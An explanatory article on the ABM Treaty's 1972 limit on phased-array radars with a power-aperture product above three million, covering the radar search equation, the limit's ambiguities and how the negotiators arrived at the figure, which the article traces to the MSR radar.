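# The ABM Treaty's power-aperture limit on large phased-array radars

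## What did the ABM Treaty forbid, and what did its radar limit say?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to deploy large phased-array radars, a type of radar well suited to missile defence, except in a few listed cases. A radar counted as large if its mean emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. Radar engineers call this quantity the power-aperture product. It served as a proxy for how useful the radar would be for shooting down ballistic missiles, which neither government could observe directly. Some laws on artificial intelligence now rely on a comparable proxy, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

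The limit was part of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force on 3 October that year. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *ABM Treaty*, it ended on 13 June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw.

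### Missile defences, and why two rivals limited them

Article II of the treaty defines an ABM system by its purpose, which is to stop "strategic ballistic missiles or their elements" in flight. Strategic ballistic missiles are the long-range rockets that carry nuclear warheads from one superpower to the other, and the "elements" are chiefly the warheads after they separate from the rocket. The article then lists the components of such a system in 1972: interceptor missiles, their launchers, and radars. The radars find an incoming warhead, track it, and supply the data used to steer an interceptor towards it.

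The American system of the time, Safeguard, had two kinds of interceptor. *Ballistic-Missile Defense*, an article on its design, describes the long-range Spartan, which could intercept a warhead above the atmosphere, several hundred kilometres from the launch site. Its powerful nuclear explosion could destroy the warhead from several kilometres away. The short-range Sprint reached only some tens of kilometres. Its nuclear charge was much smaller, so it had to get closer to the target, and the radar had to track the target more precisely. The article also counts the computers as a major component, because they controlled the radar, selected targets and guided the interceptors, but the treaty's list does not include them.

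The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the defence of their own cities because each relied on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. Each would have seen a nationwide defence on the other side as a threat to that ability and built more missiles to get through it. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that a ceiling on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), an edition of declassified documents, adds that more missiles, many carrying several independently aimed warheads, would have raised the pressure for still more defensive sites.

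Kissinger had not always argued this way. In May 1969 he advised Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest". Burr also gives weight to the fact that Congress never fully funded Safeguard and that Nixon hoped to trade it for Soviet concessions on offensive missiles. Still, the argument about the arms race is the one the two governments wrote into the preamble, and the rest of the text follows from it.

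Under Article I, the treaty's central prohibition, neither side could deploy ABM systems to defend its country's territory or "provide a base for such a defense". Article III allowed each side two exceptions, one area around the national capital and one around a field of silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area had a radius of 150 kilometres and could hold no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area for each side. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its missile-field site near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

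### Why the radars mattered most

Interceptors, which the treaty capped at 100, were easier to add quickly than large radars. A factory can build interceptors indoors, but a large radar takes years to construct in view of reconnaissance satellites. The word "base" in Article I matters so much because a country that meant to defend its whole territory would have had to start building the radars well before it needed the missiles.

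Officials on both sides stressed the importance of radar to missile defence. Moskovchenko and Belyanskiy (1978), two Soviet engineer officers, called radar "the main element" of long-range reconnaissance against ballistic missiles. In a paper for Nixon in May 1972, National Security Council staff warned that enough large radars across the Soviet Union could form a clandestine base for a territorial defence. In 1988 Powell sent President Reagan a staff paper with his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The agencies' legal and policy experts agreed at least that the ban on large phased-array radars was essential to the treaty, because the radars take years to build and so give warning of a nationwide defence.

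*C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reports a counter-argument from inside the American government. In a written answer to Congress, Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, pointed out that large radars are fixed, so an enemy can attack them directly, and that nuclear explosions can degrade their performance. He doubted that a defence relying on a few such radars would be worth having, and he reported that intelligence analysts disagreed about how well the Siberian radar suited missile defence. His argument bears on how a Soviet defence would have fared in a war, but it does much less damage to the case for the limit, which rested on warning time. Even a vulnerable radar takes years to build, and a rival would still have had to treat its construction as a signal.

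Large radars were difficult to classify because they also warn of attack, watch satellites and track aircraft. Article II counts a radar as an ABM radar if a state built and deployed it "for an ABM role" or if it is of a type tested "in an ABM mode", and a role depends partly on intention. The American delegation had raised the problem in July 1970, in a statement printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It said that the Soviet early-warning radars Americans called Hen House could detect and track warheads at great distances and therefore had "a significant ABM potential" whatever their official purpose. Article VI(a) forbids giving ABM capabilities to other radars or testing them in an ABM mode, but the National Security Council staff thought such provisions "general but vague". American negotiators wanted a firmer rule for what they called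 OLPARs, "other large phased-array radars", meaning those that nobody had declared to be part of an ABM system.

### What a phased-array radar is

A radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo. An older radar points its beam by turning the antenna. A phased-array radar has a fixed face covered with many small radiating elements. Their waves combine into a beam, and slightly shifting the timing (the "phase") of each element's waves changes the beam's direction. Since nothing heavy has to move, the beam can jump from one part of the sky to another almost at once, so one radar can repeatedly check many objects.

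This mattered because an attack might consist of many warheads arriving together. *NIKE-X System*, a chapter of the Bell Laboratories history of American missile defence, names large phased-array radars and fast, reliable data processing as the two advances that made defence against such an attack conceivable. The State Department (1972), in its article-by-article analysis of the treaty for Nixon, likewise described electronic scanning as "a capability especially useful for ABM purposes".

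### The words of the limit

The three-million limit is in a separate document, not in the treaty's sixteen articles. The heads of the two delegations initialled this document on the day the treaty was signed. It contains seven agreed statements, and the limit is in the sixth, usually called Agreed Statement F. The letter is an editor's label, and the published text notes that the letters were added. In the statement, the parties "agree not to deploy phased-array radars having a potential ...". The statement then lists the exceptions.

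Agreed Statement F restricts only deployment, so it did not restrict design work or laboratory development. Article V, by contrast, bars the parties from developing, testing or deploying sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile systems. Neither document defines "deploy", so it is unclear whether the limit applied to a half-built radar. Article II expressly includes components "under construction", but only components of ABM systems, and Statement F was aimed mostly at radars that officially had other purposes. The American government read the rule as covering construction, and the paper that Powell forwarded in 1988 describes it that way.

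The limit covered only phased-array radars, so a radar with a turning antenna fell outside it however big it was. The radar's purpose made no difference unless one of the exceptions applied. The State Department's reason was that, above a certain size, even a phased-array radar meant for air defence or air traffic control would have "an inherent capacity for ABM use".

In the treaty, a radar's "potential" is a power multiplied by an area, a measure based on the physics of searching the sky for small, distant objects. The term is easy to misread because in ordinary English a radar's ABM potential would be everything it might contribute to a missile defence, including its location and its computers. Article III(b) uses "potential" without defining it, and the definition appears only in the agreed statements.

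"Mean emitted power" is the power that the antenna radiates, averaged over time, not the electricity that the installation draws from the grid. A pulsed radar is not transmitting for much of the time, so its mean power is well below the peak power of each pulse. For example, a hypothetical radar that emits pulses of 5 million watts and transmits 1% of the time has a mean emitted power of 50,000 watts.

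"Antenna area" is the size of the radiating face. If the invented radar has a face of 60 square metres, its potential is 50,000 × 60, or three million. If the face were doubled to 120 square metres, the owner would have to halve the mean power to keep the same potential. The rule did not cap either factor separately, so a state could build a large radar with low power or a small one with high power. The text gave no instructions for counting a radar with several faces, or one with separate antennas for sending and receiving.

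Agreed Statement F restricted only phased-array radars with a potential "exceeding" three million, so a radar at exactly three million was lawful. A state could deploy any number of phased-array radars at or below that limit, provided that they were not ABM radars and that it did not give them ABM capabilities or test them in an ABM mode.

### Three million at the missile field

The treaty used the same figure to limit the radars at the permitted ICBM site. Article III(b) allowed each side two large phased-array ABM radars there, "comparable in potential" to the corresponding ones that were operational or under construction at such a site when the treaty was signed. It also allowed up to eighteen other ABM radars, each with less potential than the smaller of the two large ones.

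This formally applied equally to both countries, but the State Department noted that only two radars fitted the description, both American: the Perimeter Acquisition Radar (PAR) and the Missile Site Radar (MSR), which the United States was building near Grand Forks as part of Safeguard. The Soviet Union had not started work at any missile-field site, so the two American radars were the standard for any it might build at one.

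Under Agreed Statement B, the potential of the smaller of the two large radars, the MSR, "is considered for purposes of the Treaty to be three million". This is a legal value and can differ from the radar's actual product, which the National Security Council staff put at "just less than 3 million" in its paper for Nixon. Before the negotiators agreed on the figure, the Soviet side claimed for a time to believe that the MSR was far larger. The treaty and the agreed statements give no figure for the PAR.

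Together, B and F required each of the eighteen lesser radars to be below three million but allowed a non-ABM phased-array radar elsewhere to be exactly three million. The MSR, at its agreed value, would have met the general limit even without an exception, but the PAR needed one.

Around Moscow and Washington, Article III(a) limits radars by the ground they occupy, whereas the treaty's other numerical limits on radars depend on power and antenna area. The article confines the radars to six circular complexes, each no more than three kilometres across, but sets no ceiling on their potential. The National Security Council staff estimated that each circle had room for about one large radar or a few smaller ones.

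### The exceptions

Agreed Statement F allows a phased-array radar above three million in five cases.

- Article III: ABM radars at the permitted sites, under the rules just described.
- Article IV: ABM radars for development or testing at agreed test ranges. In 1972 these were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific for the United States, and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan for the Soviet Union. The article caps the launchers at a side's test ranges at fifteen but sets no number for radars.
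- Article VI: early-warning radars, on conditions about where they stand and which way they face.
- Radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space", such as satellites.
- Radars that serve as "national technical means of verification". This is the treaty's term for a state's own satellites, listening posts and other sensors, with which it checks the other side's compliance without entering its territory. A radar that observes the other side's missile tests is an example.

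An early-warning radar warns of a missile attack but does not guide interceptors. Article VI(b) allowed each side to deploy new ones only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar at the border facing outward covers little of the interior, and the State Department said the rule was meant to make it less likely that such radars could help defend points inside the country. Existing early-warning radars could stay where they were.

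The last two exceptions carry no such conditions. Each side could build space-tracking radars of any size, in any number, anywhere. The National Security Council staff defended this by arguing that each side needed only a few radars for space tracking and verification, and that these were the easiest kinds to tell apart from ABM radars. That may have been a fair judgement about the radars of 1972, but the exceptions meant that the two sides again had to judge a radar's purpose, which the power-aperture limit had been meant to avoid. In the 1980s the two governments quarrelled over whether any exception covered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia.

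### A ban

Agreed Statement F adds a prohibition to the treaty. It opens with "The Parties agree not to deploy", whereas five of the seven agreed statements open with "The Parties understand" and clarify the treaty's meaning. Deploying a phased-array radar with a power-aperture product above three million was therefore a breach unless the radar fell within one of the five exceptions. Exceeding the limit did not trigger a requirement to notify the other side, apply for permission or accept an inspection.

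The treaty did not require either side to declare the power or antenna area of any radar. Under Article XIII, either government could raise questions about compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint US-Soviet body set up by the treaty, but the other supplied information there "on a voluntary basis". Otherwise, each side relied on its own national technical means under Article XII, so it had to work out from its own observations whether the product of a foreign radar's power and antenna area exceeded three million.

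## Why does power times antenna area indicate what a radar can do against missiles?

A missile-defence radar has to find a warhead before it can track it or guide an interceptor to it. The textbook *Radar System Performance Modeling* calls this task volume search when the target could be anywhere in a large part of the sky. The distance at which a radar can find a warhead this way depends on its mean emitted power multiplied by its antenna area, the product that Agreed Statement F capped at three million.

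Designers of missile-defence radars used the same relation. Johnson, who was technical director of the Army office in charge of Safeguard, writes in *Ballistic-Missile Defense Radars* that the PAR needed its large power and antenna area mainly for wide-angle search. Engineers still use the relation. For example, the MathWorks function *radareqsearchpap* computes the power-aperture product that a search radar needs for a given range.

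The relation is the search form of the radar equation:

R⁴ = P A s t / (4π k T L (S/N) W)

R is the greatest range, in metres, at which the radar can detect the target. P is the mean emitted power in watts and A the antenna area in square metres. The other symbols describe the target, the search and the radar's receiver:

- s is the target's radar cross-section, the area in square metres that expresses how strongly it reflects radar waves.
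- t is the time, in seconds, that the radar has to scan its part of the sky once.
- W is the size of that part of the sky, as a solid angle in steradians. The whole sky above the horizon measures about 6.3 steradians.
- k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which converts a temperature into an energy.
- T is the noise temperature in kelvin. It expresses as a single temperature all the random noise that competes with the echo.
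- L stands for losses. If L is 10, a tenth of the ideal signal survives.
- S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, the number of times stronger than the noise an echo must be before the radar treats it as a target.

### Deriving the equation

O'Donnell's *Introduction to Radar Systems* (2002) derives the equation, and *RADAR Equation* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the Milwaukee School of Engineering, does so in much the same way. The derivation is easiest to understand by tracing the energy from the antenna to the target and back.

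Suppose the beam stays on one patch of sky for τ seconds. In that time the radar emits P × τ joules. An antenna that radiated equally in all directions would spread this energy over a sphere with an area of 4πR² by the time it reached the target. A real antenna concentrates the energy in a beam, and engineers call the factor by which it does so the gain, G. The gain equals 4πA/λ², where λ is the wavelength, so a larger antenna or a shorter wave produces a narrower and more intense beam. The energy that crosses each square metre at the target's distance is therefore

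P τ G / (4πR²) = P τ A / (λ² R²)

The target scatters some of this energy. Multiplying by the cross-section s gives the amount, which spreads over another sphere of area 4πR² on its way back. The antenna catches the part that falls on its own area A, and losses divide the result by L:

echo energy = P τ A² s / (4π λ² L R⁴)

The radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the range because the signal weakens with the square of the distance on the way to the target and again on the way back.

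The echo competes with noise from the receiver's own electronics, the ground, the atmosphere, the sun and the galaxy. If the receiver's bandwidth matches the length of the signal, about kT joules of noise arrive along with the echo. Dividing the echo energy by kT gives the signal-to-noise ratio for one beam position:

S/N = P τ A² s / (4π λ² k T L R⁴)

At this stage the equation still depends on the wavelength and on the square of the antenna area. This is the right form when the target's direction is already known, and engineers use versions of it for tracking.

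A searching radar has to divide its time among many beam positions. One beam covers a solid angle of about λ²/A steradians, so the radar needs about WA/λ² positions to cover the whole of W. If it has t seconds for all of them, each position gets

τ = t λ² / (W A)

Putting this value of τ into the previous equation removes the wavelength and one of the two factors of A. Solving for R⁴ then gives the search equation.

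The wavelength cancels because a narrower beam puts more power on a target but needs more positions to cover the same sky. Suppose the hypothetical radar from the previous section, with a mean power of 50,000 watts and a face of 60 square metres, scans one steradian in ten seconds. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, it needs 6,000 beam positions and can spend 1.7 milliseconds on each. At 50 centimetres, the beam covers 25 times the solid angle and is 25 times weaker at any point, but the radar needs only 240 positions and can spend 42 milliseconds on each. The target receives the same energy per scan in both cases.

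The derivation assumes that the beam is equally strong throughout and ends sharply at its edge. Real beams weaken towards the edge, and O'Donnell puts the resulting loss at 2 to 4 decibels, or a factor of about 1.6 to 2.5. Engineers include this loss in L. Wavelength can also affect the result indirectly, because a warhead's radar cross-section depends on it.

### A radar at exactly three million

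The following inputs are illustrative. They do not describe any particular radar or warhead, and the treaty specifies none of them.

- P × A = 3,000,000
- s = 0.1 square metres
- t = 10 seconds
- W = 1 steradian, about a sixth of the sky above the horizon
- T = 500 kelvin
- L = 10
- S/N = 20

The numerator is 3,000,000 × 0.1 × 10, or 3,000,000. The denominator is 4π × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 500 × 10 × 20 × 1, or about 1.73 × 10⁻¹⁷. Dividing gives R⁴ = 1.73 × 10²³, and taking the fourth root shows that the radar can find the warhead at about 645 kilometres. A warhead flying straight towards the radar at 7 kilometres per second covers that distance in about 90 seconds.

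The radar receives only a tiny fraction of the energy it emits. In ten seconds the hypothetical radar emits 500,000 joules, enough to bring a litre and a half of water to the boil. At 645 kilometres this energy is spread over 416,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Germany. The warhead scatters about a ten-millionth of a joule, and after losses the receiver gets about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of signal, roughly 20 times the noise energy of about 7 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

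Most of the inputs have precedents. The scan of one steradian in ten seconds, the temperature of 500 kelvin and the loss factor of 10 match a search-radar performance chart that O'Donnell shows his students. The temperature and loss factor also match a 2003 American Physical Society study of missile defence, which used a signal-to-noise ratio of 20.9. Lewis and Postol, in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), report the study's values alongside their own estimates for the AN/TPY-2, a modern American missile-defence radar.

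The cross-section is the least certain input. Lewis and Postol assume 0.01 square metres for a cone-shaped warhead at a wavelength of 3 centimetres. Johnson gives a rule that the cross-section of a cone seen nose-on grows with the square of the wavelength, which would make it about 0.1 square metres at 10 centimetres. If the cross-section were 0.01 square metres, the range in the example would fall to about 360 kilometres and the time to just over 50 seconds. O'Donnell's chart uses a larger cross-section of one square metre and a somewhat higher signal-to-noise ratio of about 32. With those values, a radar at the limit would reach about 1,020 kilometres.

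The MSR, a real radar whose power-aperture product the treaty put at exactly three million, gives a rough check on the example. Its range against typical warheads was "several hundred kilometers," according to Johnson. The example's range fits that description, but many other choices of inputs would too.

### Why two quantities were enough

O'Donnell rearranges the equation so that everything the designer chooses stands on one side:

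P A / (k T L) = 4π W R⁴ (S/N) / (s t)

The right-hand side describes the task: how much sky the radar must search, how quickly, out to what range, for how small a target and with what certainty of detection. The left-hand side describes the radar by its power, antenna area, noise temperature and losses. The treaty's definition of potential omits the last two.

Leaving out noise and losses reduces accuracy only a little, because they differ much less between competent designs than power and area do. For the AN/TPY-2 and similar radars, Lewis and Postol list noise temperatures of about 400, 500 and 600 kelvin from different analysts, and loss factors of 6.3 and 10. The best combination of these values is 2.4 times as good as the worst, which changes the range by about 24%.

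Radars with antennas of the same area can differ in power by a factor of hundreds. O'Donnell gives the example of an airport surveillance radar with an antenna 4.9 metres wide and 2.7 metres high, or about 13 square metres. Its mean power is roughly 700 watts, so its power-aperture product is about 10,000. The MSR had a round face 4.1 metres across, which is also about 13 square metres. To reach its treaty value of three million with that area, it would have needed a mean power of about 230,000 watts. A limit on antenna area alone would have treated the two radars alike, even though the MSR's product was some 300 times larger.

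### The fourth root

A radar's range grows only with the fourth root of its power-aperture product. Tripling the product multiplies the range by about 1.32, and doubling the range requires sixteen times the product. The table applies this to the illustrative example, with every other input unchanged.

| Power-aperture product | Multiple of the limit | Range | Flight time at 7 km/s |
|---|---|---|---|
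| 1.5 million | 0.5 | 542 km | 77 s |
| 3 million | 1 | 645 km | 92 s |
| 3.3 million | 1.1 | 660 km | 94 s |
| 6 million | 2 | 767 km | 110 s |
| 9 million | 3 | 849 km | 121 s |
| 30 million | 10 | 1,147 km | 164 s |
| 48 million | 16 | 1,290 km | 184 s |
| 300 million | 100 | 2,039 km | 291 s |

A radar 10% over the limit would have breached the treaty, but in this example it would have gained about 15 kilometres of range and two seconds of warning. The exact limit is fairly unimportant, and the equation gives no particular reason to set it at three million. The range would be about 580 kilometres at two million and about 730 at five million.

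The fourth root can also hide very large differences between radars. In 2012 the National Academy of Sciences published a map that showed a proposed missile-defence radar with a range of about 3,000 kilometres. Lewis and Postol calculated about 970 kilometres for the task the radar was meant to perform, which was telling warheads from decoys. A threefold disagreement about range may look modest, but they worked out that the proposed radar would have to be about 91 times as capable to reach the Academy's figure. (Their measure included the antenna gain, as is usual for a radar that knows where its target is.)

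Range is the only quantity in the equation that responds so weakly to power times area. A radar with three times the product can search three times as much sky at the same range, search the same sky in a third of the time, or find a warhead with a third of the cross-section. Johnson uses a version of the equation for the PAR that omits range, so that the amount of sky searched per second is directly proportional to power times area. A 10% excess is still small, since it allows the radar to search only 10% more sky, but a threefold excess would be a substantial gain for a designer who already had enough range and wanted wider coverage.

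A radar can also see further by scanning more slowly or searching less of the sky. O'Donnell asks his students how a radar that searches out to 1,000 kilometres could reach 2,000. It would need sixteen times the power, sixteen times the antenna area, a scan that takes sixteen times as long, or a search covering a sixteenth of the sky. The treaty's limit restricts only power and area. If the radar in the example searched only a patch about 14 degrees square, a sixteenth of a steradian, it could see out to 1,290 kilometres without exceeding the limit of three million.

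A slower scan is also more acceptable at long range, because the warhead takes longer to arrive. At 645 kilometres, a ten-second scan takes about a ninth of the available time. At twice that range, a twenty-second scan takes the same share. If the scan time can increase in this way, doubling the range requires only eight times the power-aperture product, rather than the sixteen times required with a fixed scan time.

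### What a wide-area defence needs

For the defence of a large area, the time between detection and interception matters most. Suppose the warhead flies straight towards the radar and the defender wants to intercept it 300 kilometres away, a distance the American Spartan interceptor could reach. A radar at the limit detects the warhead at 645 kilometres in the example, and the warhead covers the next 345 kilometres in about 49 seconds. An interceptor launched at the instant of detection would have to average about 6 kilometres per second, nearly as fast as the warhead. The radar would need some of those seconds to confirm the detection and work out the warhead's path, so the interceptor would have to be faster still.

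With detection at 1,290 kilometres, the defender would have about 141 seconds, and the interceptor would need to average a little over 2 kilometres per second. Detection at that range requires a power-aperture product of 48 million, or 24 million if the scan can take twice as long. On this simple geometry, a radar that can support long-range interception without help has to exceed the limit by a factor of roughly ten, so exceeding it by 10% or even 50% would not be enough.

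The full Safeguard plan followed this pattern. Johnson describes twelve batteries across the United States, each with an MSR, and seven PARs around the edge of the country to find warheads at long range. The PAR's antenna had about a hundred times the area of the MSR's. Johnson did not publish the power of either radar, and apologised that classification rules kept him from saying more. With equal mean power, the PAR would have had about a hundred times the MSR's power-aperture product and about 3.2 times its range against the same target.

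A state could instead try to cover its territory with many radars at the limit. The area a radar covers grows with the square of its range, and so with the square root of its product. Four radars of three million, with a combined product of 12 million, therefore cover as much ground as one radar of 48 million. But each of the four would still detect an approaching warhead only 90 seconds away. To gain time, the state would have to place some of them far forward along the route of the attack and send their data back to the interceptor sites. The general limit made a nationwide defence harder to build, but the equation does not show that it made one impossible.

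### Mean power and peak power

A pulsed radar's duty cycle is the share of time it spends transmitting. The hypothetical radar transmits pulses of 5 million watts and has a mean power of 50,000 watts, so its duty cycle is 1%.

The search equation uses mean power because detection depends on the energy that reaches the target while the beam is on it. A radar that emitted 100,000 watts half the time would deliver the same energy as the hypothetical radar and, with equally efficient processing, would search equally well, even though its peak power would be only a fiftieth as high.

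Peak power would have been a poor basis for comparing radars. The airport radar that O'Donnell describes has a peak power of 1.4 million watts but transmits only about 0.05% of the time. Its peak power times its antenna area is more than 18 million, six times the number in the treaty, although it is designed to find aircraft within about 110 kilometres. (The limit would not have covered it anyway, because its antenna turns.) Lewis and Postol estimate that the AN/TPY-2, a missile-defence radar, transmits 20% of the time, so its peak power is 5 times its mean power, compared with about 1,900 times for the airport radar.

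A cap on peak power would also have been easy to get around, since a designer could lower the peak and lengthen the pulses. Transmitter technology was already moving toward longer pulses. Johnson expected future phased-array radars to use transistors instead of high-power tubes, and he noted that transistors work efficiently only with long pulses and a high duty cycle.

Mean power, however, is harder for outsiders to determine. *ELINT*, a textbook on intercepting radar signals, explains that the easiest quantity for an eavesdropper to estimate is the peak power as concentrated by the antenna. In April 1974 a staff memo at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, recommended taking the position that enough accurate power measurements to verify the product of power and antenna area would be "difficult, if not impossible" to obtain (NRO 1974).

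### What the definition left open

*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* defines potential in a single phrase. An engineer calculating it for a real radar would have had to settle several further points.

"Antenna area" can mean the physical size of the face or its effective area, which is smaller because no antenna makes perfect use of its surface. Johnson and MSOE both use the effective area in their equations. One can also use the physical area and include the shortfall in the losses, as long as it isn't counted twice. The choice can decide whether a radar is lawful. According to Lewis and Postol, the American Physical Society study gave the AN/TPY-2 an effective area of 6 square metres and a physical area of 9.2, a ratio of about 0.65, while they considered 0.8 reasonable if generous. At a ratio of 0.65, a radar with a product of 4.6 million by physical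 area has a product of three million by effective area. The difference between the two products corresponds to a difference of about 10% in range.

A larger difficulty is deciding which antenna to count when a radar has separate ones for sending and receiving. Johnson points out that the size of the transmitting antenna does not matter for search. A bigger one narrows the beam but increases the number of beam positions, and the two effects cancel as before. A bigger receiving antenna, however, catches more of every echo, so on physical grounds it is the better one to count. The choice would have mattered for an early design of the PAR, in which the receiving antenna was about 30 metres across and the transmitting antenna much smaller. The final design used one antenna for both.

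The definition also does not specify whether "mean emitted power" is the most a radar can sustain or the power at which it actually runs, or over what period to take the mean. This matters because an operator can lower a radar's mean power by sending shorter or fewer pulses. A radar with a face of 120 square metres and transmitters that can sustain 100,000 watts has a product of 12 million at full power. At a quarter of full power, the product is exactly three million, and in the illustrative example the radar's range falls from about 910 kilometres to 645.

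If the limit applied to actual operating power, a state could build a large radar, run it at a quarter of its full power for years, and turn it up in a crisis. The other side would then lose the years of warning that the limit was meant to provide. Counting the maximum sustainable power would prevent this, but each government would have to judge a foreign radar by a power level it might never have observed.

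## How did the negotiators arrive at three million?

The figure came from an American radar, the MSR, whose power-aperture product was just under three million. In spring 1972 the American negotiators proposed that neither side build a larger phased-array radar except for a few agreed purposes. They had begun in 1971 with a rule with no number, and in March 1972 they were ready to propose one million for some radars. The Soviet side then argued from a figure of fifty million.

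The two delegations negotiated the treaty in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Gerard Smith led the Americans and Vladimir Semenov the Soviets. The White House sent Smith his instructions in National Security Decision Memoranda (NSDMs). Kissinger also negotiated privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and in April 1972 he travelled secretly to Moscow to meet Brezhnev. The two sides discussed the radar limit in both the formal talks and Kissinger's private ones.

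### A veto before a number

In July 1971, NSDM 120 instructed the delegation to seek a rule that neither side could build a new large phased-array radar without the other's agreement. Under such a rule, each government could have refused any project it distrusted, so the negotiators would not have needed to define how capable a radar had to be before it threatened the treaty.

The rule would also have given each government a veto over the other's radars for early warning, satellite tracking and air defence. The Soviet side accepted only the general provisions that became Article VI(a). The National Security Council staff reported this to Nixon without giving the Soviet reasons, but the veto was probably one of them. The Soviet Union already relied on large phased-array radars of the Hen House type to warn of attack, and it would have needed American consent to build more.

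On 26 January 1972 the Americans offered an alternative. *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*, Nixon's 23 March instructions for the next session, does not describe this offer, but it told the delegation to keep pressing for either the offer or the mutual-agreement rule. The offer may already have included the MSR, because at least two Soviet officials learned the radar's correct size in January.

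They also told it not to give final acceptance to the article on early-warning radars until the two sides had settled the OLPAR question. The two provisions depended on each other, because a state that could build large phased-array radars anywhere for other declared purposes would have lost little by putting its early-warning radars at the border.

### Circles around the capitals

Radars that openly belonged to an ABM system posed a different problem. Each side was going to have some, so the negotiators had to decide how many to allow and how powerful they could be. The Americans favoured confining them to "modern ABM radar complexes", or MARCs, the kind of circular area that the treaty uses around the capitals. This method limits the number and diameter of the circles but not the power of the radars inside them.

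Each circle the treaty allows for ABM radars covers about 7 square kilometres, so all six cover about 42 of the roughly 70,000 square kilometres in the deployment area around the capital. An ABM radar anywhere else in that area would break the rule, and a reconnaissance satellite could detect the breach without anyone having to estimate the radar's power.

In March, Nixon told the delegation to open with four circles for the defence of a capital and to go to six, the eventual number, if necessary. Confining radars to circles suited Moscow, where the Soviet Union already had a working ABM system. A ceiling on the product of power and area would have required the Americans to know that figure for the existing Soviet radars, or the Soviets to disclose it, and it might have outlawed some of them. The two sides still had to allow for older equipment, so Agreed Statement A let each side keep ABM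 radars without phased arrays that already stood in the deployment area around its capital, even outside the circles. In practice, this meant the radars around Moscow.

### One million at the missile fields

The Americans wanted to use circles at the missile fields too. Their opening position was four circles for two fields, and the delegation could go up to six for each field. The Soviet side resisted, and neither the March instructions nor the May staff paper explains why. One possible reason is that a missile field's silos are scattered over a wide area, so a defender might prefer many small radars spread among them to a few clusters that an attacker could destroy first.

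Nixon instructed Smith to explore a combination of limits on the size and number of radars if the Soviets continued to reject circles at missile fields. No ABM radar there would exceed one million watt-metres squared, the unit used in the treaty, and there would be no more radars than the permitted launchers and interceptors needed.

The proposal made an exception for "the four Safeguard radars at our two ICBM defense sites". The United States was then building these sites at Grand Forks and in Montana, each with a PAR and an MSR. All four radars had power-aperture products above one million. Any radar the Soviet Union built at a missile field would have been limited to less than about a third of the power-aperture product of the smaller American type.

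This proposal was hard to sell. The National Security Council staff complained that the Soviets insisted on strict equality, by which the Soviets meant identical ABM systems. The Soviets had also argued that they needed two or three missile-field sites to match one American site, because a single American field held about 150 missiles and theirs held fewer. The staff called this reasoning specious, since a defence's capacity depends on its interceptors and radars, not on how many missiles it protects. But the same point counted against the American exception, which let only one side have large radars and so allowed that side more defensive capacity.

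On 1 May, NSDM 164 dropped the figure of one million and called instead for radars with a smaller power-aperture product than the MSR. Brezhnev had by then proposed that each side defend its capital and one missile field, so the Americans would keep two large radars at a missile field instead of four. Using the MSR as the limit roughly tripled the permitted product of the smaller radars. The limits for ABM sites and for OLPARs were now both based on the MSR.

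### "A small problem"

The Americans had meanwhile made their proposal on OLPARs specific. Neither side would be allowed to build one larger than the MSR, except for verification or for tracking objects in space. The Soviets apparently accepted this on 22 April. The staff paper's editors cite the record of one of Kissinger's conversations with Brezhnev. The Soviet wording was ambiguous, but the Americans had reason to think this would not matter.

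About a week later the Soviets raised what they called a "small problem" with the definition of power-aperture levels. They said they had thought the MSR's power-aperture product was fifty million, about 17 times the true figure.

The American proposal would have made the MSR the ceiling for every future OLPAR. If the MSR counted as fifty million, each side could build OLPARs up to that figure. The same ceiling would have applied to the lesser radars at a missile field. The Soviets could therefore accept the American text unchanged and still end up with a limit many times looser.

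The National Security Council staff could not decide whether the Soviets had accepted the proposal and then regretted it, or had meant from the start to look conciliatory and claim a misunderstanding afterwards. The staff had reason to be suspicious, because at least two Soviet officials had known the correct size since January.

An honest mistake is also possible. The staff described the American measure as antenna area times "the radar's power", without specifying mean or peak power. A Soviet engineer who used peak power would have got a much larger product. If the MSR had transmitted about 6% of the time, a mean-power product of three million would have corresponded to a peak-power product of fifty million. Peak power is also easier to estimate from intercepted signals, so a Soviet intelligence service would more probably have had that figure. The staff did not raise this explanation,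 and it does not account for the two officials who already knew the answer. The final text specifies "mean emitted power", which rules out that confusion.

### Why fifty million was unacceptable

The staff told Nixon that a standard of fifty million was "so high as to be almost meaningless" and that it implicitly accepted every radar below it.

The search equation supports the first. The table uses the illustrative radar and warhead from the previous section, and the defender again tries to intercept the warhead 300 kilometres away. The last two columns show the time between detection and interception, and the average speed an interceptor would need if it launched at the moment of detection.

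| Power-aperture product | Origin of the figure | Detection range | Time available | Interceptor speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | American instructions of March 1972, for missile fields | 490 km | 27 s | 11 km/s |
| 3 million | The MSR, rounded up | 645 km | 49 s | 6 km/s |
| 50 million | Soviet claim about the MSR | 1,300 km | 143 s | 2 km/s |

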